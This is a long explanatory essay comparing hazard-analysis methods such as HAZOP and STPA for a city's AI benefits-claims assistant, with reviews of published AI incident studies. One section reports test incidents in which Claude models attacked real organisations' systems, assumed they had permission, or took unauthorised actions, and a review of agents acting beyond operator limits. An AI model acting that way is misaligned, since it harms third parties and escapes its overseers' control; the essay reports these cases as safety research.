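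Other changes are unplanned. Caseworkers may begin to overturn fewer recommendations, or more claimants may send documents in a language the developer never tested. The city needs to measure such changes and decide what level will trigger a review. For example, it could repeat the planted-mistake test every three months and review its staffing if caseworkers overturned fewer than 80% of the planted mistakes. It should also start a review whenever it cuts caseworkers, even if the latest test result was good.

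## How many hazards each method finds in controlled comparisons

The benefits office can write requirements only for hazards it has found, so the city needs to know how many a method is likely to miss. Researchers have studied this by having different teams, or people using different methods, analyze the same system and then comparing their lists of hazards. STPA produced longer lists than older methods in some studies and lists of similar length in others, and each method often found hazards that another missed. These studies covered systems such as train doors, car brakes and chemical plants. None covered systems built on modern AI models or tested an aspects register.

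### Measuring a list when nobody knows the total

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards, so researchers have to compare each team's list with something else. Suppose two teams study the benefit-claims assistant separately. The first lists 24 hazards and the second lists 30. Eighteen hazards appear on both lists, so the teams found 36 in total. These 36 hazards belong to eight types, and the first team found examples of six. Accident reports later describe ten hazards, and the first team had listed seven of them.

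| Measure | Calculation | Result for the first team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Hazards the team found ÷ hazards all teams found | 24 ÷ 36 = 67% |
| Coverage | Types of hazard the team found ÷ types all teams found | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the team had found ÷ all hazards in accident reports | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| Capture-recapture | Estimated total N = N1 × N2 ÷ N12, where N1 and N2 are the lengths of the two lists and N12 is the number of hazards on both | N = 24 × 30 ÷ 18 = 40, of which the team found 60% |

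Capture-recapture comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, tag and release them, then see what share of a second catch has tags. Here the first team's hazards are the tagged ones. They make up 18 of the second team's 30, or 60%, which suggests that the first team had found 60% of all the hazards. The total would then be 40, with four hazards missing from both lists.

None of these measures gives the true total. A hazard that every team missed doesn't lower anyone's recall or coverage. Capture-recapture allows for such hazards, but it assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Validity uses outside evidence, but that evidence arrives late. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, point out that accidents may not have revealed every hazard even by the time a system goes out of service.

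They also report figures for HAZOP from a 1985 study by Suokas, who measured its coverage at 89% and its validity at 71%, meaning that it missed nearly three in ten of the hazards in the accident reports. Suokas defined coverage differently, counting only hazards of the kind that the method is meant to look for, which makes the 89% less impressive. The results also depended on the analyst. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

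### Two contractors with the same brief

Caseley and colleagues tried capture-recapture on a real purchase by the UK Ministry of Defence. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three related safety tasks and the other 350. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment, and a different auditor did so at the end without seeing the earlier results.

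| Time of comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor seemed to have found 85% to 88% of the hazards, and only about one hazard seemed to be missing from both lists. Caseley and colleagues suggest that 85% may be a reasonable result early in a project.

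That may be too optimistic, because a large overlap can also mean that both contractors found the same obvious hazards. Suppose the equipment had 80 hazards, 30 obvious and 50 obscure. If each contractor found all the obvious ones and ten obscure ones, including two that both found, each would list 40 hazards and 32 would appear on both lists. The estimate would be 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50, which is 30 too few. The contractors' actual lists were much like these, so the true total could be well above 47.

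The auditors also had to judge which entries described the same hazard. They could match "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level" fairly easily, although the second phrase might also cover noise that reveals a position to an enemy. They had more difficulty matching one contractor's "human error" with three separate entries on the other's list, one of which was inadequate training. Such decisions considerably affect the estimated total, which would have been 55 if the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35.

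Comparing the lists was useful even if the estimate was wrong. Only one contractor had listed excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation. The ministry was able to tell the winning contractor about some possible omissions from its list. The benefits office could do something similar by having two small teams work separately for a day before combining their lists.

The two contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. On two others, their ratings were three levels apart, with one contractor calling the hazard negligible and the other catastrophic. Differences between the two designs, such as one using more toxic materials, explained most of the discrepancies.

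### STPA against methods that look for failures

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they work back from an unwanted event to its causes.

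The experiment involved 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Every group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. For each task, the students had two hours of training and two hours for the analysis. Each group then handed in a single list of software safety requirements.

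| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage of types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.700 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.633 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.400 | 88 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness between all three methods were statistically significant, as was the extra time STPA took. The students found the methods about equally easy to use and understand.

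The recall figures for the three methods add up to exactly 1, so the total probably includes duplicates. Students using different methods on a train door would almost certainly write some of the same requirements, and if the researchers had counted each shared requirement only once, the sum would be more than 1. In that case, 0.443 means that 44% of all the entries came from STPA, not that STPA found 44% of the known requirements. A long list from one method would also automatically lower the scores of the other two.

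STPA's lead is partly due to its groups working longer. STPA's recall was 36% higher than FMEA's, but only about 10% higher per hour of work. But the STPA groups used almost all of their two hours on average, so they might have found more with a longer session.

The experiment produced only nine lists, three for each method. The researchers counted requirements but didn't test whether they would have prevented accidents. Abdulkhaleq, who created a software tool for STPA, also had a stake in the result. In *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, Rodríguez and Díaz mention this tool as a way to automate the analysis. The students didn't know the experiment's hypotheses, which reduces the risk that they favoured STPA.

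*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a much more even result. The researchers studied a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes the car if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA, then another used FMEA without seeing the earlier results. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers counted 13 in common, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA.

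The types of hazard were also similar, and FMEA found many software errors, though some of STPA's supporters had said it couldn't. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals between components. Only one analyst used each method, so it is impossible to tell how much of any difference came from the method and how much from the analyst.

Matching was a problem here too. In the researchers' own table, two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so 13 FMEA hazards match only 11 from STPA. That leaves 11 STPA hazards unmatched, not 9. Capture-recapture would estimate 36 hazards in total if 13 are shared, or 42 if 11 are. Neither estimate is reliable, because the methods may be good at finding different hazards, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

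By the researchers' own count, an analyst who used only one of the methods would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 known hazards. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods complemented each other. They also note that people who had helped develop STPA ran the earlier studies comparing it with FMEA and similar methods.

In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) later compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could go wrong. They preferred STPA for deriving requirements for several software-heavy systems that interact.

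### STPA and HAZOP on the same design

HAZOP resembles STPA more closely than FMEA does, because its guide words largely overlap with STPA's four types of unsafe control action. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), of the Finnish research centre VTT, tried HAZOP and STPA on a design for a container terminal where driverless carriers would share the roads with lorries, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians.

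Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The two teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, many of which involved commands that arrived late or in the wrong order. The main difference was that STPA can help analysts find cases where the system works as designed and still does harm, as with the 14-day deadline for a payslip that the employer hasn't yet issued. HAZOP gives little help in finding such cases.

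This was a qualitative study, and the researchers deliberately didn't count the scenarios. The teams had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on what to analyse, which may have made their results more alike. Heikkilä and colleagues found that everyone taking part in STPA needed to understand the method much better than in a HAZOP, where an experienced leader could guide newcomers.

They also questioned the *STPA Handbook*'s claim that, in all evaluations comparing STPA with traditional methods, STPA found every scenario the traditional methods found, and more. The handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

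Rodríguez and Díaz found a counterexample when they applied STPA to an oil vaporiser for which the HAZOP standard already contains a worked analysis. Both analyses included the danger of too little oil flowing. The guide word "other than" also led the HAZOP analysts to consider what would happen if another material, such as water, entered with the oil. The STPA tables omitted this possibility. Rodríguez and Díaz suggest adding a hazard for the presence of water, but an analyst could do this only after thinking of that possibility.

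STPA also added detail that HAZOP lacked in an analysis of a chemical reactor, which needs cooling water because two ingredients give off heat when they react. A HAZOP team applying "no" to the cooling water would record a possible rise in temperature. Using STPA, Rodríguez and Díaz listed all 64 combinations of the two ingredient flows and the cooling flow, and found 18 of them hazardous. Losing the cooling water is safe if either ingredient is also absent, so one solution is to shut off the ingredients when the cooling fails. But the table of combinations grows quickly. For a reactor with five control valves, it had 243 rows, even with fewer settings for each valve.

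These are worked examples by two researchers, who had also modified STPA for chemical plants, so they show what each method can find but not how often it does. In *Hazard analysis*, Sultana, Okoh and colleagues (2019) compared the methods on ship-to-ship transfer of liquefied natural gas. They concluded that STPA complements HAZOP, but cautioned that one case isn't enough to generalise from. Heikkilä and colleagues considered both studies and others, including Yousefi and Rodriguez (2019), and could not tell whether either method was clearly better.

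The strongest result for STPA comes from a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant, which Leveson (2026) describes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. A team of HAZOP experts had analysed the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A valve that supplied sealing gas should have closed when another part of the plant shut down, but the HAZOP team hadn't identified the need for this. A team of STPA experts identified it, though they knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant started up. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

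This study checks the methods' findings against a real accident, so it comes closer to measuring validity than the others do. But it covers only one accident, which HAZOP missed and STPA found, and one is too few to calculate a detection rate. The researchers also put HAZOP at a disadvantage by choosing a plant where an accident had followed a HAZOP, because they already knew that HAZOP had missed something. If the HAZOP had revealed the problem and engineers had fixed it, the fire would not have happened and the plant would not have qualified for the study.

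Leveson, who created STPA and so has a stake in the comparison, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. Leveson also objects that many of the published ones compare expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA, and use very simple systems. If so, those studies may underestimate STPA.

### Failures that testing has not yet revealed

The comparisons so far count hazards that people thought of by studying a design. Developers of AI systems can also run the system many times and estimate how likely the next run is to reveal a new kind of failure. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this, which is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test claims revealed 30 kinds of failure that occurred exactly once, the next claim would have about a 3% chance of revealing a new kind.

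A developer who checks such a figure after every test and stops as soon as it looks good enough will sometimes stop because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it.

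The method treats testing as a series of bets. In a simplified version for the benefits office, the city wants to be 95% confident that the next claim has less than a 1% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. It starts with a score of 1. After each test claim, it multiplies the score by 1.005 if nothing new has gone wrong, and by 0.505 if a new kind of failure has appeared. If the chance of a new kind were exactly 1%, the score would on average stay the same, because

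0.99 × 1.005 + 0.01 × 0.505 = 1

If the chance were higher, the score would tend to fall. In either case, the score would have at most a 1 in 20 probability of ever reaching 20, so the city can stop testing if it reaches 20. That would take 601 claims if no failures appeared. Each new kind of failure would add about 138 claims, so ten of them would bring the total to nearly 2,000, or about 12 days' work for the office. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, which usually lets the developer stop sooner.

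Li and colleagues tested it on records of 5,001 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 categories. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated rounds of testing, against a target of 95%, the upper limit stayed above the true chance of a new kind of failure throughout the first 3,000 sessions. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%.

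Checking that many sessions by hand takes a lot of work. In one variation, a language model labelled most sessions and the researchers used accurate labels only for a sample. This cut the number of accurate labels from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

This method doesn't need two independent teams, as capture-recapture does, and it applies directly to modern AI. But it doesn't estimate how many hazards exist, and the result depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. If the city put every wrong recommendation into one category, testers would soon stop finding new kinds, even though a misread payslip and an old address need different safeguards. Testers would also have to recognise each failure when it occurs.

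The test claims must also resemble the claims the assistant will handle later, unless the testers know exactly how they differ and correct for the differences. For example, a test in July would not include claims with deadlines during the December holidays.

Li and colleagues also warn that the method ignores how much harm a failure does. Suppose one claim in 40,000, or about one a year, triggers a failure that causes a family to lose its home. A test of 2,000 claims would have about a 5% chance of including such a case, so the city could easily meet its 1% target without seeing that failure. A caseworker in a HAZOP or STPA session might think of it without any test claims.

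## How the methods fare against real AI incidents

Reports of harm that AI systems have already caused provide an independent check on hazard-finding methods, because they describe failures that actually happened. Studies of these reports trace much of the harm to how people used, supervised or misused a system, and much of the rest to the system's own errors. But nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of capability lists, aspects registers, HAZOP and STPA in which teams applied them to AI systems that later caused incidents. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence of which method would have found the hazards, although they are good evidence of where hazards arise.

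### Six mechanisms in 200 incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses, and it held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identified six ways AI systems in the database had led to harm, then checked them against 200 randomly chosen incidents.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake intimate images of people without their consent |
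| Misuse | A user does harm with a system meant for something else | Criminals use a chatbot to help write malicious software |
| Attack | An outsider makes the system misbehave | Users get past a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results | Software in Arkansas miscalculates hours of home care |
| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge don't catch or correct a bad result | Reviewers accept false accusations of cheating in an English test |
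| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Scheduling software gives Starbucks workers unpredictable shifts |

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents, or 44.5%, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents (24%), someone intended harm, but it was unclear from public reports whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause it. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the shares do not add up to 100%.

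The 89 failures are a good reason to test systems for errors, but most tests for dangerous capabilities would not have revealed errors like the one in Arkansas. Software there decided how many hours of home care people with disabilities received. It handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, so more than 19% of recipients got the wrong number of hours. Neither the state agency nor the supplier noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

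In the English-test case, people also failed to correct the software. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for candidates who had sent somebody else to take the test. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled people's visas because of these decisions.

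Harm can also occur when the software works as intended. After Chicago's police installed a system that detects gunshots, officers went out on about 70 of its alerts a day, which doubled the number of dispatches. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number. A test of how well the microphones recognised gunfire would not have predicted this delay.

Hoffmann concludes from the many incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. These incidents show that harm doesn't require a powerful model, but they can't establish how strong the correlation is, because Hoffmann didn't measure each system's capability or count how many similar systems were in use.

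Suppose 900 recorded incidents involved single-purpose systems and 100 involved general-purpose models. If organisations were using 9 million single-purpose systems and 100,000 general-purpose models, there would be one incident per 10,000 single-purpose systems and one per 1,000 general-purpose models. The more capable general-purpose models would be ten times as likely to be involved in a recorded incident, despite accounting for only a tenth of incidents. Capability also seems to matter more for misuse, since Hoffmann found that misuse incidents more often involved general-purpose models.

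### Seven losses and 14 hazards

Engineers can use STPA before an accident and a related method, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), after one. In CAST, they draw the control structure that existed at the time of the accident and ask why each person or machine in it acted as they did. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) reports work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on 100 incidents from the same database.

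The 100 incidents involved only seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards, none of them specific to AI. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage, often because a moving machine came too close to something. People also commonly lost freedom, income or benefits because an organisation penalised them or withheld a benefit.

The hazard at the top of the benefits office's STPA list is again that the city withholds payment from an eligible household. A welfare adviser could have identified it without knowing anything about language models. Walsh and Schulker add that the unsafe commands, the scenarios that lead to them and the remedies may still be specific to AI.

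The total of 14 is low partly because analysts using this approach describe hazards in general terms. Walsh and Schulker also kept only incidents with tangible harm, or an imminent risk of it, so their list may under-represent humiliation and other harm that is harder to observe.

They applied CAST in full to one incident, in which a health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. Black patients in the programme were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model was failing to select other Black patients who needed care.

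The developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care for the same illness, so their costs, and therefore their scores, were too low. CAST also revealed why nobody corrected this:

| Who | What they did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Chose cost as the measure of need | They knew little about the medical and social context and had no better measure |
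| Administrators | Approved the model | They couldn't see how it worked and got no feedback on its results |
| Doctors | Left patients with complex needs out of the programme | They trusted the model and had similar biases |

Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing the results for each group of patients. They also suggest letting the model advise doctors or check their decisions, though this would help only if the doctors didn't share its bias. The benefits office's caseworkers might likewise agree with a wrong recommendation from the assistant because it matches their own mistaken belief.

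The case shows that an error in a model can have causes in several offices. Walsh and Schulker started from a known disparity, so the case doesn't show that an STPA team would have found the problem in advance.

### Incidents involving children, and systems with several components

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents that harmed or could have harmed children, and assigned each incident one main cause.

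| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or human use | 779 | 58.5% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 14.7% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% |

Technical failures make up a much smaller share of incidents in Jiao and colleagues' sample than AI failures do in Hoffmann's. The two studies cover different people and systems, and they also count differently. Hoffmann could assign several mechanisms to one incident, whereas Jiao and colleagues recorded only the cause closest to the harm, which can hide an earlier fault in the model.

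The categories also overlap. Snap added a chatbot to an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues blame the deployment, but a better model might have adapted its answers to a child's age. Two coders independently classified 150 of the incidents, and their agreement on causes was 0.67 by Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers call these results provisional.

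Two of the cases Jiao and colleagues discuss show how evaluating individual outputs can miss harm. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police responded and handcuffed the student because nobody had to confirm the alarm first. In the other case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule.

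*Compound AI System Reliability* covers failures closer to those a software team would see. For this study, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems with at least two AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the incidents by where the problem began:

- finding the right documents (38 incidents)
- generating an answer (31)
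- using tools (29)
- coordinating the components (28)
- passing data between components (24)

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed its automatic checks but was wrong. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a routine update changed how a system indexed its documents but not how it searched them. The system then wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained. If this happened to the benefits office's store of guidance, the assistant could give wrong advice on well over a thousand claims before anyone noticed.

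This supports the HAZOP practice of examining what passes between components. But Paul and Nandy included only systems with several components, so their study can't show how common such failures are among all AI incidents. They also left out organisational failures, such as having too few staff on call, though causes of this broad kind dominate the child-related incidents.

### Incidents during tests

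Some of the best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in developers' tests, which a city's analysis of its own office would not cover. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

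The models' behaviour also contributed. Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing its task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test.

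Anthropic then recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not hold in real systems, but they suggest that changing the model can reduce the danger even when the deployment context stays the same.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. Accidental access therefore does not fully explain such incidents.

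These cases support the developers' practice of putting cyberattacks and loss of control on their capability lists. They give less support to the tests that go with those lists, because Anthropic's audits before release gave no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

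The incidents were also rare. Anthropic initially found three among 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. That search missed a batch of runs containing the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 22 incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. Only one happened in deployment. Evaluations accounted for twelve and internal tests for six, and the other three began in a training or evaluation environment and spread to public services.

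Most of the 22 incidents happened before there was a customer, which is evidence against waiting for a customer to analyse the context. But Bouke included only incidents with a first-hand source, such as a report from the developer, an evaluator or a regulator. Developers have begun to publish such reports about their tests, while a company whose agent deletes the wrong files may not report it. One in 22 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of such incidents that happen in deployment.

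Bouke also separates the agent's part in an incident from that of its surroundings. For each attempt at a task,

e = a × b

where e is the probability of an effect outside the permitted limits, a is the probability that the agent tries to go beyond them, and b is the probability that the attempt succeeds. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents tried something prohibited in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt led to an effect. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in only three.

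Halving either a or b halves e. A developer can reduce a through training, and whoever runs the system can reduce b through permissions and isolation. Bouke cautions that a and b are not independent, because what an agent tries depends partly on what its surroundings allow.

In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's surroundings let it affect an outside system. This is almost true by definition, since an agent can't affect an outside system unless something lets it. Developers also have less reason to report attempts that their safeguards blocked. A more useful finding is that at least six incidents involved tasks the agent could not complete within its limits. In 13 of the 22, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help.

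Developers could therefore require an agent to stop when a task is impossible, and make sure that it is able to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model tried to abandon its task, but an error in the setup prevented it. Bouke also reviewed 102 evaluations of agents and found that only 26 fully treated stopping safely as a separate outcome.

### What incident records leave out

Most of these records come from the press. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that attract attention, and so may under-represent integration harm. In the study of incidents involving children, 1,143 of the 1,331 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain that this monitor also relies on media reports. Losses that the press doesn't cover, such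 as a household losing a month's rent money, are unlikely to appear in either collection.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, covered more than 18,000 people. One student was handcuffed because of the weapons detector's mistake. A database might count each case as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, or on whether events that could have caused harm should count at all.

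The collections also don't count systems that worked without incident, so researchers can't use them to calculate how often a given kind of system causes harm. Anthropic's review of its test runs is a rare exception, but it covers only one company's tests.

Catastrophes are probably missing from these studies because none has happened, since an attack planned with AI that killed thousands of people would certainly make the news. Their absence is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, ten years without one would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 26%. The chance may also change as models improve. Developers who list dangerous capabilities are trying to prevent these events, so a record of smaller failures can't show whether they are succeeding.

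Reports of near misses could fill part of this gap. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

Public reports may also omit the causes of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that voluntary databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning and activity logs. Without these, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood its instructions, followed malicious text on a web page or got a faulty result from a tool. A researcher who has only a newspaper article will tend to record the cause that the journalist noticed.

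A team can still use incomplete records to identify possible hazards. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) recommends searching by a system's intended use, because a search by model or supplier returns many irrelevant incidents and misses relevant ones. In its method, a language model writes a short statement of the purpose of each planned system and of the system involved in each past incident, and software compares the statements. The benefits office could find the Arkansas case this way, although the two systems use different technology.

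Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how well the matching works, and they warn that finding no match doesn't mean there is no risk. Trustible, the company that developed the matching, employs Kornilova and sponsors the database.

### Google's use of STPA

Google has used STPA on large software systems, which are closer to AI than chemical plants are. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how the engineers who keep Google's services running have adopted STPA and CAST. An earlier pilot, run by Falzone and Thomas in 2021, concerned service outages rather than harm done by AI.

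Google started training staff in STPA that year with a class of 40, and reports that the method has revealed unknown problems in time to prevent outages. In *STPA for Software Workshop*, Klein, Barroso and Holtaus (2026) attribute most of the outages that nobody is looking for to complex interactions, which can occur even when every part works as specified.

Google presumably finds the method useful, since it keeps investing in it, but its reports of success do not compare the results with those of teams that spent the same time on HAZOP, or of experienced engineers using no formal method. It is also hard to know which of the problems would have caused an outage if nobody had fixed them.

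Other claims for STPA rely on hindsight. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts applied it to a past Amazon Web Services outage and concluded that it would have uncovered the problems. The blogger argues that such problems are obvious once explained, and that the hard part is knowing what to pay attention to. That is a good argument for a systematic method, but it also weakens this example, because the blogger already knew where to look.

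### Five incidents in hindsight

The table below has the same weakness because it gives the author's judgment, in hindsight, of whether each method would have prompted a team to consider the hazard. Nobody applied the methods to these systems for this comparison. "Capability list" means the domains in the EU Code and California's SB 53.

| Incident | Capability list | Aspects register | HAZOP | STPA |
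|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care hours | No: calculating hours takes no dangerous ability | Partly: it would list the decision on hours, but not errors for particular illnesses | Yes: "less" suggests too few hours, and "other than" a misread illness | Yes: withheld care is a hazard, and the agency lacked feedback on mistakes |
| English-test voice check | No: matching voices is not on the lists | Partly: it would list the accusations, but not why reviewers might accept them | Yes: "more" suggests too many flags | Yes: reviewers may accept a false flag if they believe the software is accurate |
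| Starbucks shifts | No: scheduling is not on the lists | Yes: changing shifts is a routine activity that affects workers' income | No: the schedules matched the design | Partly: only if the team counts unstable income as a loss |
| School weapons detector | No: recognising objects is not on the lists | Partly: it would list false alarms, but the team might score them as unlikely | Yes: "other than" suggests a harmless object, and the team would trace what follows | Yes: police may respond to an alarm when there is no weapon |
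| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Partly: the lists include cyberattacks and loss of control, but not network errors | Partly: internet access is an aspect, but the design included none | Yes: "as well as" suggests an extra connection | Yes: the model may attack a target that is real when it has been told otherwise |

HAZOP and STPA each get four "yes" ratings, the register gets one and the capability list gets none. These totals depend largely on which incidents the table includes. If it included a case of somebody using a general-purpose model to help make a weapon, the capability list would get a "yes" and a HAZOP of one customer's office would get a "no".

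The ratings also favour methods that involve many questions. A HAZOP of 12 parts, with three properties each and 11 guide words, produces 396 combinations. Somebody who knows what went wrong can nearly always find one that fits. A team working before the incident would have to notice that combination among the hundreds, judge it credible and follow its effects far enough to see the harm. The HAZOP team at the school might have stopped at "the detector mistakes an object" without considering what the police would do.

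Some ratings could easily have been different. If Starbucks had stated that workers must get their shifts two weeks ahead, the guide word "late" would have led a HAZOP team to the problem. If the Arkansas team had included someone with cerebral palsy, an aspects register might have been enough.

Developers may fail to address a hazard even when everybody recognises it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. Developers were generally well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them when preparing a project and choosing a model. A method that only adds to the list of known dangers might change very little for these developers.

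### A fair test of the methods

A fair test would give teams the information that was available before an incident, and compare what they found with what later happened. It would need rules like these:

| Part of the test | Rule | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | An outside organiser draws them at random from incident records and adds similar systems with no known incident | Somebody picks cases that suit one method |
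| Documents | Teams see only designs, contracts, instructions and test results from before the incident, without names | Teams work backwards from the outcome |
| Teams | The organiser assigns people to methods at random and gives them equal training; some teams use no formal method | Better analysts make a method look better |
| Time | Every team gets 16 person-hours for each system | A method gets a longer list because its users worked longer |
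| Scoring | Two judges compare the lists with the incident reports without knowing which method produced each list | Judges favour a method they like |

Teams might recognise a famous incident even with the names removed, so the organiser should prefer obscure ones and ask the teams afterwards whether they recognised any. Teams that use a language model would need one whose training data ended before the incident, since a later model's training data might include reports of it. The organiser would also have to rewrite every list in the same format, because the judges could identify a team's method from a phrase like "unsafe control action".

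The main score would be validity, the share of hazards in the incident reports that a team had found. Judges would need a strict definition of a match, written in advance. For example, "the software may give too few hours of care to people with cerebral palsy" should count as predicting the errors in Arkansas, but "the software may make mistakes" is too vague.

The test should also score false alarms, or a team could do well by listing everything it could think of. A hazard may be real even if it has not yet caused an incident, so sector experts would have to judge whether each entry was credible. Suppose a team lists 40 hazards, including two of the three in the incident report, and the experts reject ten entries as impossible or trivial. The team's validity would be 67% and its false-alarm rate 25%. The experts could also check whether the team had ranked the real hazards near the top and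 written requirements that would have prevented the harm.

A small test would probably be inconclusive. If one method found the main hazard in 14 of 20 systems and another found it in 10, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to 50. A test would need about 93 systems per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%. Testing every method on the same systems might reduce that number.

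If four groups each used a different method, a fifth used none, and every group spent 16 person-hours on each of 93 systems, the work would take 7,440 hours, or about four years for one person. That excludes the time spent on training, judging and persuading companies to release old documents. This is a lot of work for a university department but little for a large AI developer or a government.

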